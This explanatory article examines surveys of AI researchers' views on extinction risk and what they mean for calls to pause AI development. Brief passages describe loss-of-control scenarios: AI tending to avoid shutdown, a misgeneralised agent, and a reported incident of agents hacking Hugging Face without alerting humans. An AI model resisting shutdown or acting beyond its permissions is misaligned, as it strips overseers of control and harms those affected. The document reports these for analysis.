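# Do AI researchers and opponents of AI take existential risk seriously, and what does it mean for a pause?

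## What does it mean to take existential risk from AI seriously?

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the risk that AI causes humanity to die out or permanently lose control of its future. Some of the scientists who built the field and some heads of its leading companies describe this risk as real and pressing, while others in the field think it far-fetched. The dispute matters for policy because several groups want governments to pause the development of more powerful AI, and the best-known reason for a pause is fear of extinction. A common reply is that few AI researchers and few opponents of AI believe it could end humanity, so the case for a pause rests on the fear of a minority.

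That reply contains two factual claims, one about researchers and one about opponents of AI, and then an inference. Evidence for the claim about researchers is easy to find. Karanam sorted thousands of researchers' written worries for a team at University College London and, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, answers the title's question with "Our survey suggests not". Sara Hooker, then head of the research nonprofit Cohere for AI, told VentureBeat in 2023 that existential risk had been a "fringe topic" at a large machine learning conference that May. For the claim about opponents, the blogger Andy Masley points to a poll by the news site Heatmap in which very few people who opposed data centres, the computing facilities on which AI runs, gave reasons connected with AI safety. Some opponents reject the fear outright, as Lennard (2026) does in *Tech CEOs’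 Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*.

Even if both claims were true, the inference would not follow automatically. A minority can be right, and people can want a pause to protect jobs or a local water supply. Not everyone accepts the claim about researchers, either. The treaty proposal *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) starts from the opposite premise, that there is a "broad consensus in the field" that catastrophe from AI is a significant threat. Both camps cite surveys of the same profession. Much of the contradiction arises because people use the words "existential" and "seriously" loosely.

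### Extinction, disempowerment and loss of control

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who introduced the concept of existential risk, defined it in *Existential Risks* (2002) as a risk whose bad outcome would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The definition covers extinction, but also futures in which people survive with their prospects permanently ruined. Bostrom would not count a conventional world war or a decade-long totalitarian regime, however horrible, because humanity could recover.

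"Existential risk" is still jargon, as the Future of Humanity Institute (2015) acknowledged when it recommended sometimes saying "extinction risk" instead, which everyone understands. Its meaning varies outside the specialist literature. For example, Schneier on Security's *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important* (2026) applies the term to the concentration of wealth and power in technology companies. Anyone who searched the writings of AI's opponents for the phrase and counted that essay as agreement with Bostrom would probably be wrong.

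Disempowerment is the outcome in which humans survive but permanently lose the power to decide what happens to them. Surveys often ask for a single probability that covers both disempowerment and extinction, though respondents may rate them differently. In the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk*, from February 2026, one participant put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment. Respondents also disagree about what counts as disempowerment. Another participant would not use the term if considered human preferences still had a major influence on the future, even with no present-day humans around.

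Loss of control could lead to either of these outcomes, but it need not. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines it as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, when regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), uses a looser definition, in which humans lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, even if only temporarily. Some definitions even include failures that already occur, according to Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers*. A person can therefore expect loss of control under one definition and think it impossible under another.

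### How AI might bring this about

Most accounts concern systems more capable than today's, either artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people at nearly all intellectual tasks, or superintelligence, which would far surpass the best humans at them. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* describes two broad paths to catastrophe. People could use a very powerful AI as a weapon, for instance to design a pathogen, or they could lose control of it.

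The second path begins with how developers train modern AI systems. They reward some outputs over others rather than writing in goals line by line, so a system may learn something other than what they intended. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Researchers call such a system misaligned. This error is harmless in a game, but Bostrom's 2002 example shows the same kind of error in a superintelligence. People ask it to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. The example involves no malice, but it does depend on instrumental convergence, the prediction that advanced systems with very different goals will tend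 to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as avoiding shutdown.

The same report lists three conditions for loss of control: AI systems must be able to undermine human control, they must tend to do so, and people must deploy them where they can do harm. Experts disagree about all three. In February 2026 the report judged that AI agents could not yet operate autonomously for as long as loss of control would require. By September, amid new warnings from inside the industry, Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* could list several incidents in which companies' agents had gone onto the internet and carried out unapproved activities. In one of them, swarms of OpenAI's agents hacked the software platform Hugging Face without alerting any human.

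Humans can also lose control without an AI rebellion. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and their co-authors, who call this gradual disempowerment: several systems of society each move away from human influence, and the danger comes from their interaction. For example, a firm hands its decisions to AI because its rivals have done so, and a government department does the same. No single step looks catastrophic, but people may end up unable to reverse the combined effect. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) counts passively ceding control as loss of control, alongside cases in which AI actively undermines it. A survey respondent who considers only an AI revolt may well give a lower risk estimate than one who also considers gradual disempowerment.

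### Four meanings of "seriously"

The most familiar test of whether people take the risk seriously is how probable they think it is. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which AI Impacts ran and 2,778 published AI researchers answered. One question asked how likely it was that advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". On a related question about the long-run effects of AI that outperforms humans, 58% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, 38% gave them at least 10%, and one in ten gave them at least 25%. Depending on the cut-off, a writer could accurately report that a majority, a large minority or a small minority of respondents take the risk seriously.

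Agreeing that the risk deserves attention is a weaker commitment. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks. Since these shares add up to 120%, at least about a fifth of the sample must have agreed with both statements. The two views are consistent, because a danger can be exaggerated and still merit study.

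Naming extinction as one's main worry is a much stricter test, because each respondent can give only one answer. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) reports that only 3% of the researchers who answered the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" in 2024 wrote about existential risk. Karanam bases "suggests not" on this survey, but also cautions against relying on the 3% alone, because a larger group wrote about the control or alignment of advanced AI.

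Taking the risk seriously can also mean supporting action that requires sacrifice. 70% of ESPAI respondents said that society should give AI safety research a higher priority, but a researcher gives up little by saying this. Slower progress would delay products and perhaps set back careers. About 35% said that a slower pace over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity's future. Even this answer only states a preference and doesn't commit them to supporting a particular law.

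The same person can pass some of these tests and fail others. Elena, an invented respondent, trains AI models to read medical scans. She puts the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 5% and agrees that researchers should study the danger, but her main worry is that hospitals will trust faulty diagnoses. She opposes a pause because it would delay tools that save patients. Elena counts as a researcher who sees a real risk of extinction if the cut-off is 5%, but not if it is 10% or if the survey counts only people who name extinction as their main worry. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) takes a similar position, granting that very capable AI could pose extreme risks but arguing that more urgent harms should come first. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk* goes further. It calls extinction by a rogue AI extremely unlikely and denies that it needs to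 be a global priority, though it allows that talk of extinction may draw policymakers' attention to AI safety.

### Medians, means and shares

People in the field call a personal estimate of the probability of catastrophe "p(doom)". Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, has put his at 10% to 20%, and told CNN that anyone who gives such numbers is "really just making a wild guess", as Axios reports. Survey reports combine hundreds of these guesses into one figure, which depends on the method used to combine them.

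Suppose five people answer 0%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 64%. The median is the middle answer, 5%. The mean is the sum divided by five, 16%. The share who answer 10% or more is 40%. If the person who answered 64% changes their answer to 14%, the mean falls to 6%, but the median and the share don't change. Real answers are similarly lopsided. On the ESPAI question about extinction or disempowerment, the median was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, because a minority gave very high numbers.

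A median of 5% means that half of the researchers put the probability of extinction at 5% or more, not that 5% of them expect extinction. The 3% that O'Donovan and colleagues report is a share of people, so it measures something different, although the two figures often appear side by side.

### Whose opinion is it?

ESPAI and the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues both recruited people who had published AI papers, most of whom do not study catastrophic risk for a living. AI safety researchers, who study how to prevent severe harm from advanced AI, are a small part of the profession and answer very differently. Field's survey measured agreement that people overstate catastrophic risks, on a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 means strong agreement. Safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and industry staff 3.57. Only about ten safety researchers took part, so the size of the gap is unreliable,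 but its direction fits other evidence. The 59 respondents to the survey of AI safety leaders, all attending a summit on existential risk, gave a median of 25%. Selection explains at least some of this, since people who think the danger is remote seldom make a career of working on it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports an even higher median, between 40% and 60%, from the audience of a Harvard event on the subject, who answered a question adapted from ESPAI. That audience had chosen to come, so its answers do not show what the general public thinks, which only representative polls can measure.

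Company leaders are few but often quoted. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10% to 25%, whereas Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia argues against any slowdown. Both have a lot of money at stake. Opponents of AI are harder to define. They include campaigners who fear extinction, residents who fight a nearby data centre, and AI ethics critics, who focus on present harms such as bias and surveillance. The groups overlap. Hinton is an AI researcher who has prominently warned about the risk. Timnit Gebru, a leading ethics critic, is a computer scientist who once co-led a research team at Google.

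Some of the confusion between these groups dates from 30 May 2023, when the extinction claim entered mainstream public debate. That day the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Meta's leaders did not sign. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) reported that the organisers wanted to "open up discussion" of severe risks that people found difficult to voice. The signatories agreed that the risk deserves attention but did not commit to a probability or a pause, and the company heads among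 them went on building more powerful systems.

In this debate, a pause is a deliberate halt to developing more powerful AI until a stated condition is met. Proposals range from the six-month stop that an open letter requested earlier in 2023 to an internationally agreed halt. A pause differs from a slowdown, which lets work continue at a lower pace, and from a ban, which has no planned end. Many local campaigns instead want a data centre moratorium, which would temporarily stop new data centres from being built but let research continue in existing ones.

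## How likely do AI researchers think human extinction is?

The fullest evidence comes from ESPAI, which Katja Grace of AI Impacts led in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In the first three waves, the median respondent put the chance of extinction, or something about as bad, at 5% or 10%, depending on the question, but individual answers vary widely.

The newest results are from the 2024 wave of ESPAI, which AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* sums up as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* cites a survey dated December 2024 in which the median for extinction or extreme disempowerment was 10%, a quarter of researchers answered 1% or less, and another quarter answered 25% or more. The date and wording fit ESPAI, so these may be the 2024 wave's figures. Even if they are, they don't show that researchers became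 more worried after 2023, because one of the 2023 questions also had a median of 10%.

### How the 2023 survey worked

The 2023 wave drew the most respondents, and the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published a peer-reviewed account of it in October 2025. Grace's team collected the names of about 21,800 people who had published in 2022 at five leading AI conferences or in one leading AI journal, and found email addresses for 92% of them. Of the 18,459 people whose addresses worked, 2,778 (15%) responded.

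Very large surveys rarely get response rates much higher than that. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* cites an analysis of 199 surveys that found a median response rate of 26%, but predicted about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. Grace points out in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, her 2025 defence of ESPAI's methods, that the University College London survey of AI researchers got 4%. To raise ESPAI's response rate, her team offered $50 for a survey that took a median of 16 minutes, and sent at least four reminders. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so that worried researchers would have no special reason to accept.

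Nearly all participants answered two questions about catastrophe. For the general question, they were to suppose that "high-level machine intelligence" will one day exist, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divided 100% probability among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

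Each respondent also received one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The plain question asked how likely future AI advances were to cause this outcome. The control question asked how likely people's inability to control advanced AI systems was to cause it. The 100-year question was the same as the plain one but covered only the next 100 years. Software assigned the questions at random, so any large difference between the groups' answers should come from the wording.

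| 2023 question | Respondents | Median | Mean | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General ("extremely bad" outcome) | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| Plain | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Control | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| 100-year | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

According to AI Impacts, 95% of all respondents answered one of the three questions about extinction, though the smaller numbers in the last three rows have led some readers to think that most people skipped the subject.

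### Why the same survey supports opposite headlines

Answers to the control question and the plain question differ much less than their medians do, as the last column of the table shows. The median was 10% on the control question and 5% on the plain one, but the share of respondents who gave 10% or more was 51% on the control question and 47% on the plain one. Respondents seem to favour round numbers such as 5% and 10%, so moving from just under half to just over half was enough to double the median. The same caution applies to the 10% that Hanania reports.

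The control question should have produced the same or lower answers, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction or disempowerment. Instead, the randomly chosen group asked about loss of control gave a higher probability than the group asked about all causes. Each person saw only one version of the question, so no individual contradicted themselves. The same thing happened in 2022. Mentioning a specific cause probably makes the outcome easier to imagine.

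People also cite means of 14% to 19%, which all come from the three extinction questions. The mean on the general question was lower, at 9%, even though "extremely bad" could include outcomes short of extinction and respondents were told to assume that very capable machines would exist. The format may explain the difference. On the general question, respondents had to divide 100% among five outcomes, so a higher probability for "extremely bad" left less for the other four. On each extinction question, they gave only a single probability.

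Journalists could therefore accurately report either that few AI researchers expect doom or that half see a real chance of catastrophe. The first claim would rest on the 68% who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, and on the fact that only one in ten gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 25% chance. The second would rest on the 51% who gave at least a 10% chance on the control question. Both claims largely describe the same people. Of the 68% who were optimistic on balance, 48% still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, which amounts to about a third of all respondents.

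Hanania concludes from the spread of estimates that the field can't agree on anything. Much of the uncertainty also lies within individual researchers. In 2023, 64% of them gave some probability to both the extremely good and the extremely bad outcome. 55% also said that concerns about future risks from AI were largely or almost entirely due to misunderstandings of AI research. The question didn't specify whose concerns or which risks, so this doesn't contradict their own estimates. But it helps explain why researchers who privately answer "5%" may sound dismissive in public.

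None of the four questions is about extinction alone, which Grace counts among the survey's weaknesses. Her team added disempowerment to capture any outcome that amounts to the end of humanity, whether or not every human dies, so it is unclear how much of the 5% refers to literal extinction. Several respondents mentioned other disasters in their written comments, which is some evidence that the share is low. A headline such as "AI researchers see a 5% chance of human extinction" therefore overstates what the survey found.

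Other answers suggest that respondents had doubts about one well-known route to extinction, in which AI systems seize power. Respondents estimated how likely it was that at least some of the most advanced AI systems would have each of eleven traits in 2043. The median answer was at least an even chance for every trait except "take actions to attain power".

### How the answers changed from 2016 to 2023

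The first wave, in 2016, had 352 respondents and included the general question but none of the three about extinction. The median for an extremely bad outcome was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The median for an extremely good outcome fell from 20% in 2016 to 10% in 2022 and was still 10% in 2023.

On the general question, the mean probability given to an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023, and the share of respondents giving it at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. The extinction questions do not show a similar decline. According to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the mean went from 15.7% to 16.2% on the plain question and from 20.5% to 19.4% on the control question, while the medians did not change. The 2022 extinction figures are also less reliable, because only 149 and 162 people answered those two questions. Opinion about the danger was probably roughly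 stable.

This stability is odd, because expectations about the technology were changing quickly. In 2022 the combined forecast gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of being feasible by 2060. Fourteen months later that date had moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, but respondents' estimate of the danger had barely changed. Perhaps they thought the risk did not depend on timing, or had never connected the two answers.

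Attitudes to safety research shifted more clearly. The share of respondents who wanted society to give it a higher priority rose from 49% in 2016 to 68% in 2022 and 70% in 2023. The survey also presented an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that with advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". In 2023, 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and ratings of its importance had risen since 2016. But respondents did not generally think that working on it now was more valuable than working on other problems in AI.

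Other surveys of the profession from those years found somewhat less concern. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* summarises three of them. In 2019 Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed authors from two of the conferences that ESPAI uses, with the same five outcomes, and the median for "extremely bad" was 2%. In 2022 Julian Michael and colleagues asked researchers who work on language whether AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war, and 36% agreed. In a 2023 survey of 216 computer science professors, 72% were optimistic about where AI would leave people and 17% were pessimistic. Only Zhang's questions are similar enough to ESPAI's for a direct comparison. The 2% median in that survey suggests that the true median for the profession could be somewhat below 5% but is still above zero.

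### Did worried researchers answer more often?

Thomas Dietterich, a prominent machine learning researcher, refused to take part in ESPAI. One refusal doesn't affect the results, but the published figures would be too high if researchers who think the danger is exaggerated were much less likely to respond than those who are worried. With a response rate of 15%, this effect could be large. In 2023, about 1,560 people gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. They were 58% of respondents, but only about 8% of the researchers the invitation reached.

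AI Impacts concedes that some people decline to respond because of their opinions. In 2024 Grace's team invited non-respondents to give a reason, and of the twelve who did, two wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research, including long-term risks getting attention at the expense of "systemic problems". Grace doubts that such refusals make up as much as 10% of the total, and argues that even if they did, the effect would be small.

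A rough calculation supports that argument, but only if selective refusal was moderate. Suppose that one in ten non-respondents did not answer because they consider the risk negligible, and that the rest think like the people who answered. Adding the missing answers would move the median to about the 45th percentile of the existing answers, which is still 5%. If the share were one in six, the median on the general question would fall below 5%.

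Several checks make a large selection bias unlikely. If a strong interest in the subject had drawn people to the survey, most respondents should have reported one, but only 10.3% said they had given the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines "a great deal" of thought. Grace also found that respondents who had thought about the subject only a little or very little gave a median of 5% on the extinction questions, the same as respondents overall. Those who had thought about it a lot gave a median of 9%, which could mean that reflection increases worry or that worried people reflect more.

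Very few people left the 2023 survey when they reached the alarming questions, as 95% of respondents finished it. Even if the missing 5% were the least worried people in the sample, and another 5% with the same views skipped the extinction question, the median answer would still be 5%. The 2022 survey is weaker in this respect because only 73% finished it. About 15% of those who opened the 2023 survey looked at the first pages and left before answering anything, but extinction did not come up until the third page.

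The team also looked up public information on 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. Industry researchers were only 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women 66% as common. Neither gap matters much for the extinction questions, because industry and academic researchers had the same median and women made up only about a tenth of either group. People in Asia were somewhat less likely to respond. Respondents who had studied there gave a median of 10%, against 5% for those who had studied in Europe and North America, so a balanced sample might have given slightly higher estimates. Highly cited researchers also responded less often, but those with more than 10,000 citations were about as likely as everyone else to put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more. The share was lower, at 48%, among people with 20 years or more in their field.

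*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* surveyed a Harvard audience that came because of its interest in existential risk. The audience's mean estimate was 50.5%, about three times the ESPAI mean on the plain question, which gives a sense of how much strong self-selection can matter. The comparison is loose, because the event took place more than two years later and the survey used different wording and a different answer format. Still, ESPAI's respondents look very different from that audience.

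Part of the objection still stands, because all these checks measure demographics, interest and behaviour during the survey, not the opinions of the 85% who never answered. Grace accepts that some bias is hard to eliminate, and suggests paying a subset of people much more than $50 to see whether the answers change.

### Are the questions loaded, and can researchers forecast?

Critics also say that the survey pushes people towards thoughts of doom. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which both support work on AI risk, paid for it, and critics suspect that the questions suit the funders' views. AI Impacts replies that such funding is easy to find and creates little pressure to please anyone, and that it gave much of the money to respondents in order to reduce bias. The team also tested the questions on people who thought aloud. Half of the respondents read about everyday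 dangers such as misinformation and inequality before the survey mentioned extinction.

The charge of manipulation looks weak, since all four wordings gave medians of 5% or 10%. A milder version of the charge still holds, because all four mention extinction by name. The answers therefore can't show how many researchers would have thought of it unprompted, which is important for judging how much they think about the risk.

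The objection about forecasting skill largely holds, and ESPAI raises it too. Experts in a subject often predict its future badly, and the survey's forecasts are inconsistent. Respondents gave machines a 50% chance of being able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than humans by 2047, but the date for every *occupation* was 2116. The two milestones are nearly the same, yet the forecasts are about 70 years apart. The format of the question also changed the answers. People who named a year for a given probability expected high-level machine intelligence in 17 years, while people who named a probability for a given year expected it in 34. If forecasts of when machines will match humans are this unstable, numerical forecasts of what happens afterwards deserve even less trust.

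Grace argues that the figures are still useful as evidence of what researchers believe. People had often said that nobody who works in AI worries about existential risk, which, if true, would have been a strong reason for the public to relax. The survey shows that this claim is false, whatever the true probability. She adds that governments have to guess, because any decision to rush or restrain a technology already rests on a guess about its effects. She would treat the numbers as rough estimates that call for closer study. This defence is reasonable, but it covers only what researchers believe and doesn't justify citing ESPAI as proof that the risk is 5%.

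A related worry is that people who write "5%" may mean something far smaller. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies methods of prediction, asked college graduates for the odds of extinction from AI. Some of them first saw examples of very unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were lower than the other graduates' by a factor of nearly a million.

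AI Impacts offers several reasons to doubt that this explains ESPAI's results. A researcher who thought the risk was one in a million and wanted to give a whole number would write 0% or 1%, not 5%. Many respondents gave 10% or 50%, which are unlikely to be attempts to express tiny probabilities. AI researchers also have more mathematical training than most graduates. As far as Grace knows, the effect has been seen only once. These are good arguments, but it would be better to show AI researchers the lightning example and see what they write.

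### How trained forecasters compare

Superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, gave lower estimates than ESPAI's respondents in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, so their answers don't lessen doubts about researchers' predictions. Ezra Karger and colleagues asked participants how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* gives the medians by group. The 88 superforecasters answered 0.38%, experts on AI 3%, experts on nuclear and biological risks 2%, and 15 specialists in existential risk as a whole 4.75%.

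The AI experts' figure is not far from ESPAI's. The closest ESPAI equivalent is the 100-year question, which had a median of 5%. The tournament question excludes disempowerment and covers a shorter period, so one would expect a lower figure. The AI experts were also a small group, and the 95% confidence interval for their median runs from about 0.5% to 10%, which includes 5%.

Only the superforecasters differ much, with an estimate about an eighth of the AI experts'. They may be better at avoiding exaggerated probabilities for dramatic events, or they may know less about AI and rely too heavily on the fact that humanity has survived every earlier technology. Their track record cannot show which explanation is right, because it comes from questions that were resolved within a few years, and nobody has a record of predicting extinctions. Both groups could also be wrong. Even so, anyone who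 dismisses ESPAI because its respondents lack forecasting skill has reason to take seriously the superforecasters' estimate, which is still about 1 in 260.

The institute has since set up a regular panel in which AI experts, experienced forecasters and members of the public make specific predictions about AI. In late spring 2026 it asked about a catastrophe caused by AI that kills at least 10% of the world's population, according to Insider.gr's summary of a Bloomberg article. This includes extinction but also disasters that most people survive, so the answers set only an upper limit on the panel's estimate of extinction over the same period. The institute also scores the panel's predictions over time. If either the experts or the forecasters prove clearly more accurate about AI in the near term, that will be some reason to prefer their longer-term predictions.

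## Why do so few AI researchers name extinction as their main worry?

The median ESPAI respondent gave extinction, or something about as bad, a 5% or 10% chance. Yet when a team at University College London (UCL) asked AI researchers in 2024 what worried them most about AI, only about 3% mentioned existential risk. A researcher can give extinction a 5% or 10% chance and still worry more about something else, but that doesn't explain why so few name it as their main worry. Researchers may see AI as an ordinary technology, or they may never have heard the arguments for taking extinction seriously.

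### The University College London survey

O'Donovan and colleagues published their analysis in March 2026, using survey answers from June and July 2024. They identified 165,226 people who had posted papers in four branches of AI to an online repository since 2020, and emailed a random 99,516 of them. This group is broader than ESPAI's and includes scientists who apply AI in other fields and social scientists who study it. About 77% of respondents worked in universities or research organisations, and a quarter worked in the United States.

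The UCL team reports a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey. Grace's figure of 4% counts only the 4,260 people who finished it and consented. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* she also objects that the team's first report, *Visions, values, voices* (2025), shows no sign of an effort to reduce or measure bias in who responded. Unlike Grace's team, the UCL team did not offer to pay respondents. O'Donovan and colleagues accept that people interested in such questions were probably more likely to respond, but nobody knows whether this made worry about existential risk look more or less common than it is.

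Of the 4,260 respondents, 3,718 answered the open question about their main worry. Karanam and her colleagues tried sorting the answers with software, which didn't help, so they sorted them by hand into 51 categories. Each answer could go into as many as three. The table shows the four most common categories, followed by four that relate to existential risk.

| Category | Share of answers | What it covers |
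|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% | Deliberate harm by criminals or members of the public |
| Misuse | 9.9% | Incorrect or inappropriate use |
| Misinformation | 8.8% | False or misleading content |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% | Replacement of human workers |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% | Whether AI follows human values and stays under human control |
| Existential risk | 3.4% | Catastrophic or irreversible harm from advanced AI |
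| Advanced AI | 2.0% | Development of superintelligent or sentient systems |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% | Loss of human agency or meaning through automation |

Existential risk ranked sixteenth, behind hype (5.1%), bias (4.5%) and privacy (4.0%). But no single worry dominated, and even malicious use was named only about three times as often as existential risk. Karanam found that about the same share of researchers named existential risk in universities as in industry.

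### How many answers were about advanced AI?

The 3.4% leaves out some researchers with much the same fear. One wrote about the "eventual disempowerment of humans" as AI systems become more capable. That is an existential risk by Bostrom's definition, but the team categorized the answer as disempowerment. Another wrote that AGI was approaching and "we are not ready in terms of safety", an answer the team put in a separate category for unspecified fears about safety.

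The last four rows of the table, which cover advanced AI, add up to 10.4%, but this counts some answers more than once. The shares for all the categories add up to about 137%, so the average answer fell into roughly 1.4 of them. The double counting among the four advanced AI categories may be small. Four categories about how people use AI (malicious use, misuse, overuse and uncritical use) add up to 26.8%, and O'Donovan and colleagues report that nearly 25% of answers fell into at least one of them. If the advanced AI categories overlap to a similar degree, between 9% and 10% of answers fell into at least one.

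Not all of those answers were about existential risk. The team's example for alignment and control is a worry about handing "increasingly high-stakes decisions" to AI without knowing whether it serves our interests, which could apply to a bank's use of AI as well as to human extinction. The example for advanced AI is only a statement that AGI is the "most interesting" topic. The true share for existential risk is therefore probably between 3.4% and 10%.

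The malicious use category adds more uncertainty, because it would include a researcher who feared that terrorists would use AI to design a pathogen. Karanam notes that respondents who worried about misuse rarely said what kind, so such cases can't be counted. The team quotes one respondent in this category who explicitly dismisses rogue superintelligence and blames people who deploy much simpler systems for their own benefit.

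### Why a main worry differs from a probability

If 1,000 researchers answer both kinds of question, and 400 put the probability of extinction at 10% or more but only 30 name it as their main worry, then at least 370 of those 400 name something else. One of them might think that AI will certainly spread misinformation, because it already does, and that extinction has a 10% chance of happening some decades from now. This person would answer "misinformation", and that answer alone wouldn't show their 10% estimate for extinction.

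A top-worry question records only each person's greatest fear, so the result is compatible with almost any level of belief in extinction risk. The same 30 people out of 1,000 could have named extinction first whether all 1,000 put its probability at 10% or more or only those 30 did. The probability question has the opposite weakness, because it prompts people to think about extinction.

The UCL survey shows how much the question format matters. Respondents could also tick several items on a list of possible negative impacts. According to Tech Brew (2025), 77% ticked misinformation and fake news, 65% the use of personal data without consent and 59% an increase in cybercrime. In answer to the open question, 8.8% wrote about misinformation, 4.0% about privacy, 1.2% about security and 0.9% about fraud. Since far more researchers ticked misinformation than wrote about it, the 3.4% for existential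 risk doesn't show that the rest don't take that risk seriously, although the tick-list figures can't show how many would have ticked extinction.

In the 2023 wave of ESPAI, 1,345 respondents rated how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next 30 years. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that 86% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 79% for the manipulation of public opinion and 73% for AI that helps dangerous groups make tools such as engineered viruses. These respondents came from the same sample that gave the extinction estimates. If Grace's team had asked them for one main worry, more of them might well have named misinformation than extinction too.

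There is still a reasonable argument that the 3.4% counts against sincere belief. For someone who gives extinction a 10% chance, the expected loss is a tenth of the world's population, or about 800 million lives. Hardly any other harm from AI comes close. A person who believed the 10% and ranked worries by expected harm would name extinction, so the low share who do suggests that many don't really believe their own numbers.

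Some researchers criticise probability questions on similar grounds. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in ESPAI and later regretted it. He complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the survey focused on extinction without specifying how it would happen. O'Donovan and colleagues add that ESPAI treats researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future and leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk. The last criticism is only partly fair, since about half the respondents rated the eleven scenarios.

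People don't generally rank their worries by multiplying probability by harm. They worry more about things that are happening now, that they see in their own work or that they feel able to influence. The open-ended question therefore measures salience, meaning how readily an issue comes to mind and weighs in a person's choices. Low salience matters a great deal to anyone who hopes researchers will speak up about extinction. An estimate that someone gives only when asked may well be loosely held, but low salience is still poor evidence of how likely researchers think extinction is.

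### Specialists in AI risk also disagree about what worries them most

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people who study the dangers of AI for a living agree on the main one. It used a Delphi study, in which experts give anonymous ratings, read each other's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their own. In three rounds between September and November 2025, 272 specialists from 37 countries rated 24 risks.

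The specialists chose the three risks that most concerned them over the next five years. If they had spread their choices evenly, each risk would have been a top-three concern for 12.5% of them. Only 26.8% chose weapons and cyberattacks, the most common choice. The next most common were the centralisation of power (23.5%), large-scale disinformation and influence (22.1%), the loss of a shared sense of reality (21.6%), and AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design (21.6%).

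The same panel estimated how bad each risk could get by 2030 if nobody took extra precautions. On average, panellists gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome. They gave dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance, yet almost four in five specialists left that risk out of their top three. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth among the top concerns but only twentieth by severity. So even specialists don't simply worry most about the risks they expect to do the most damage. Saeri and colleagues suggest that this may reflect the salience of risks outside a person's own field, or concerns that the study's severity scale didn't fully capture.

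These numbers are weak evidence about extinction. The team counted either more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses as catastrophic, and humanity would easily survive financial losses of that size. Panellists estimated severity only for risks on which they had expertise, but they all chose their top concerns from the whole list. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists who volunteer for such a study may be more worried than others in their field.

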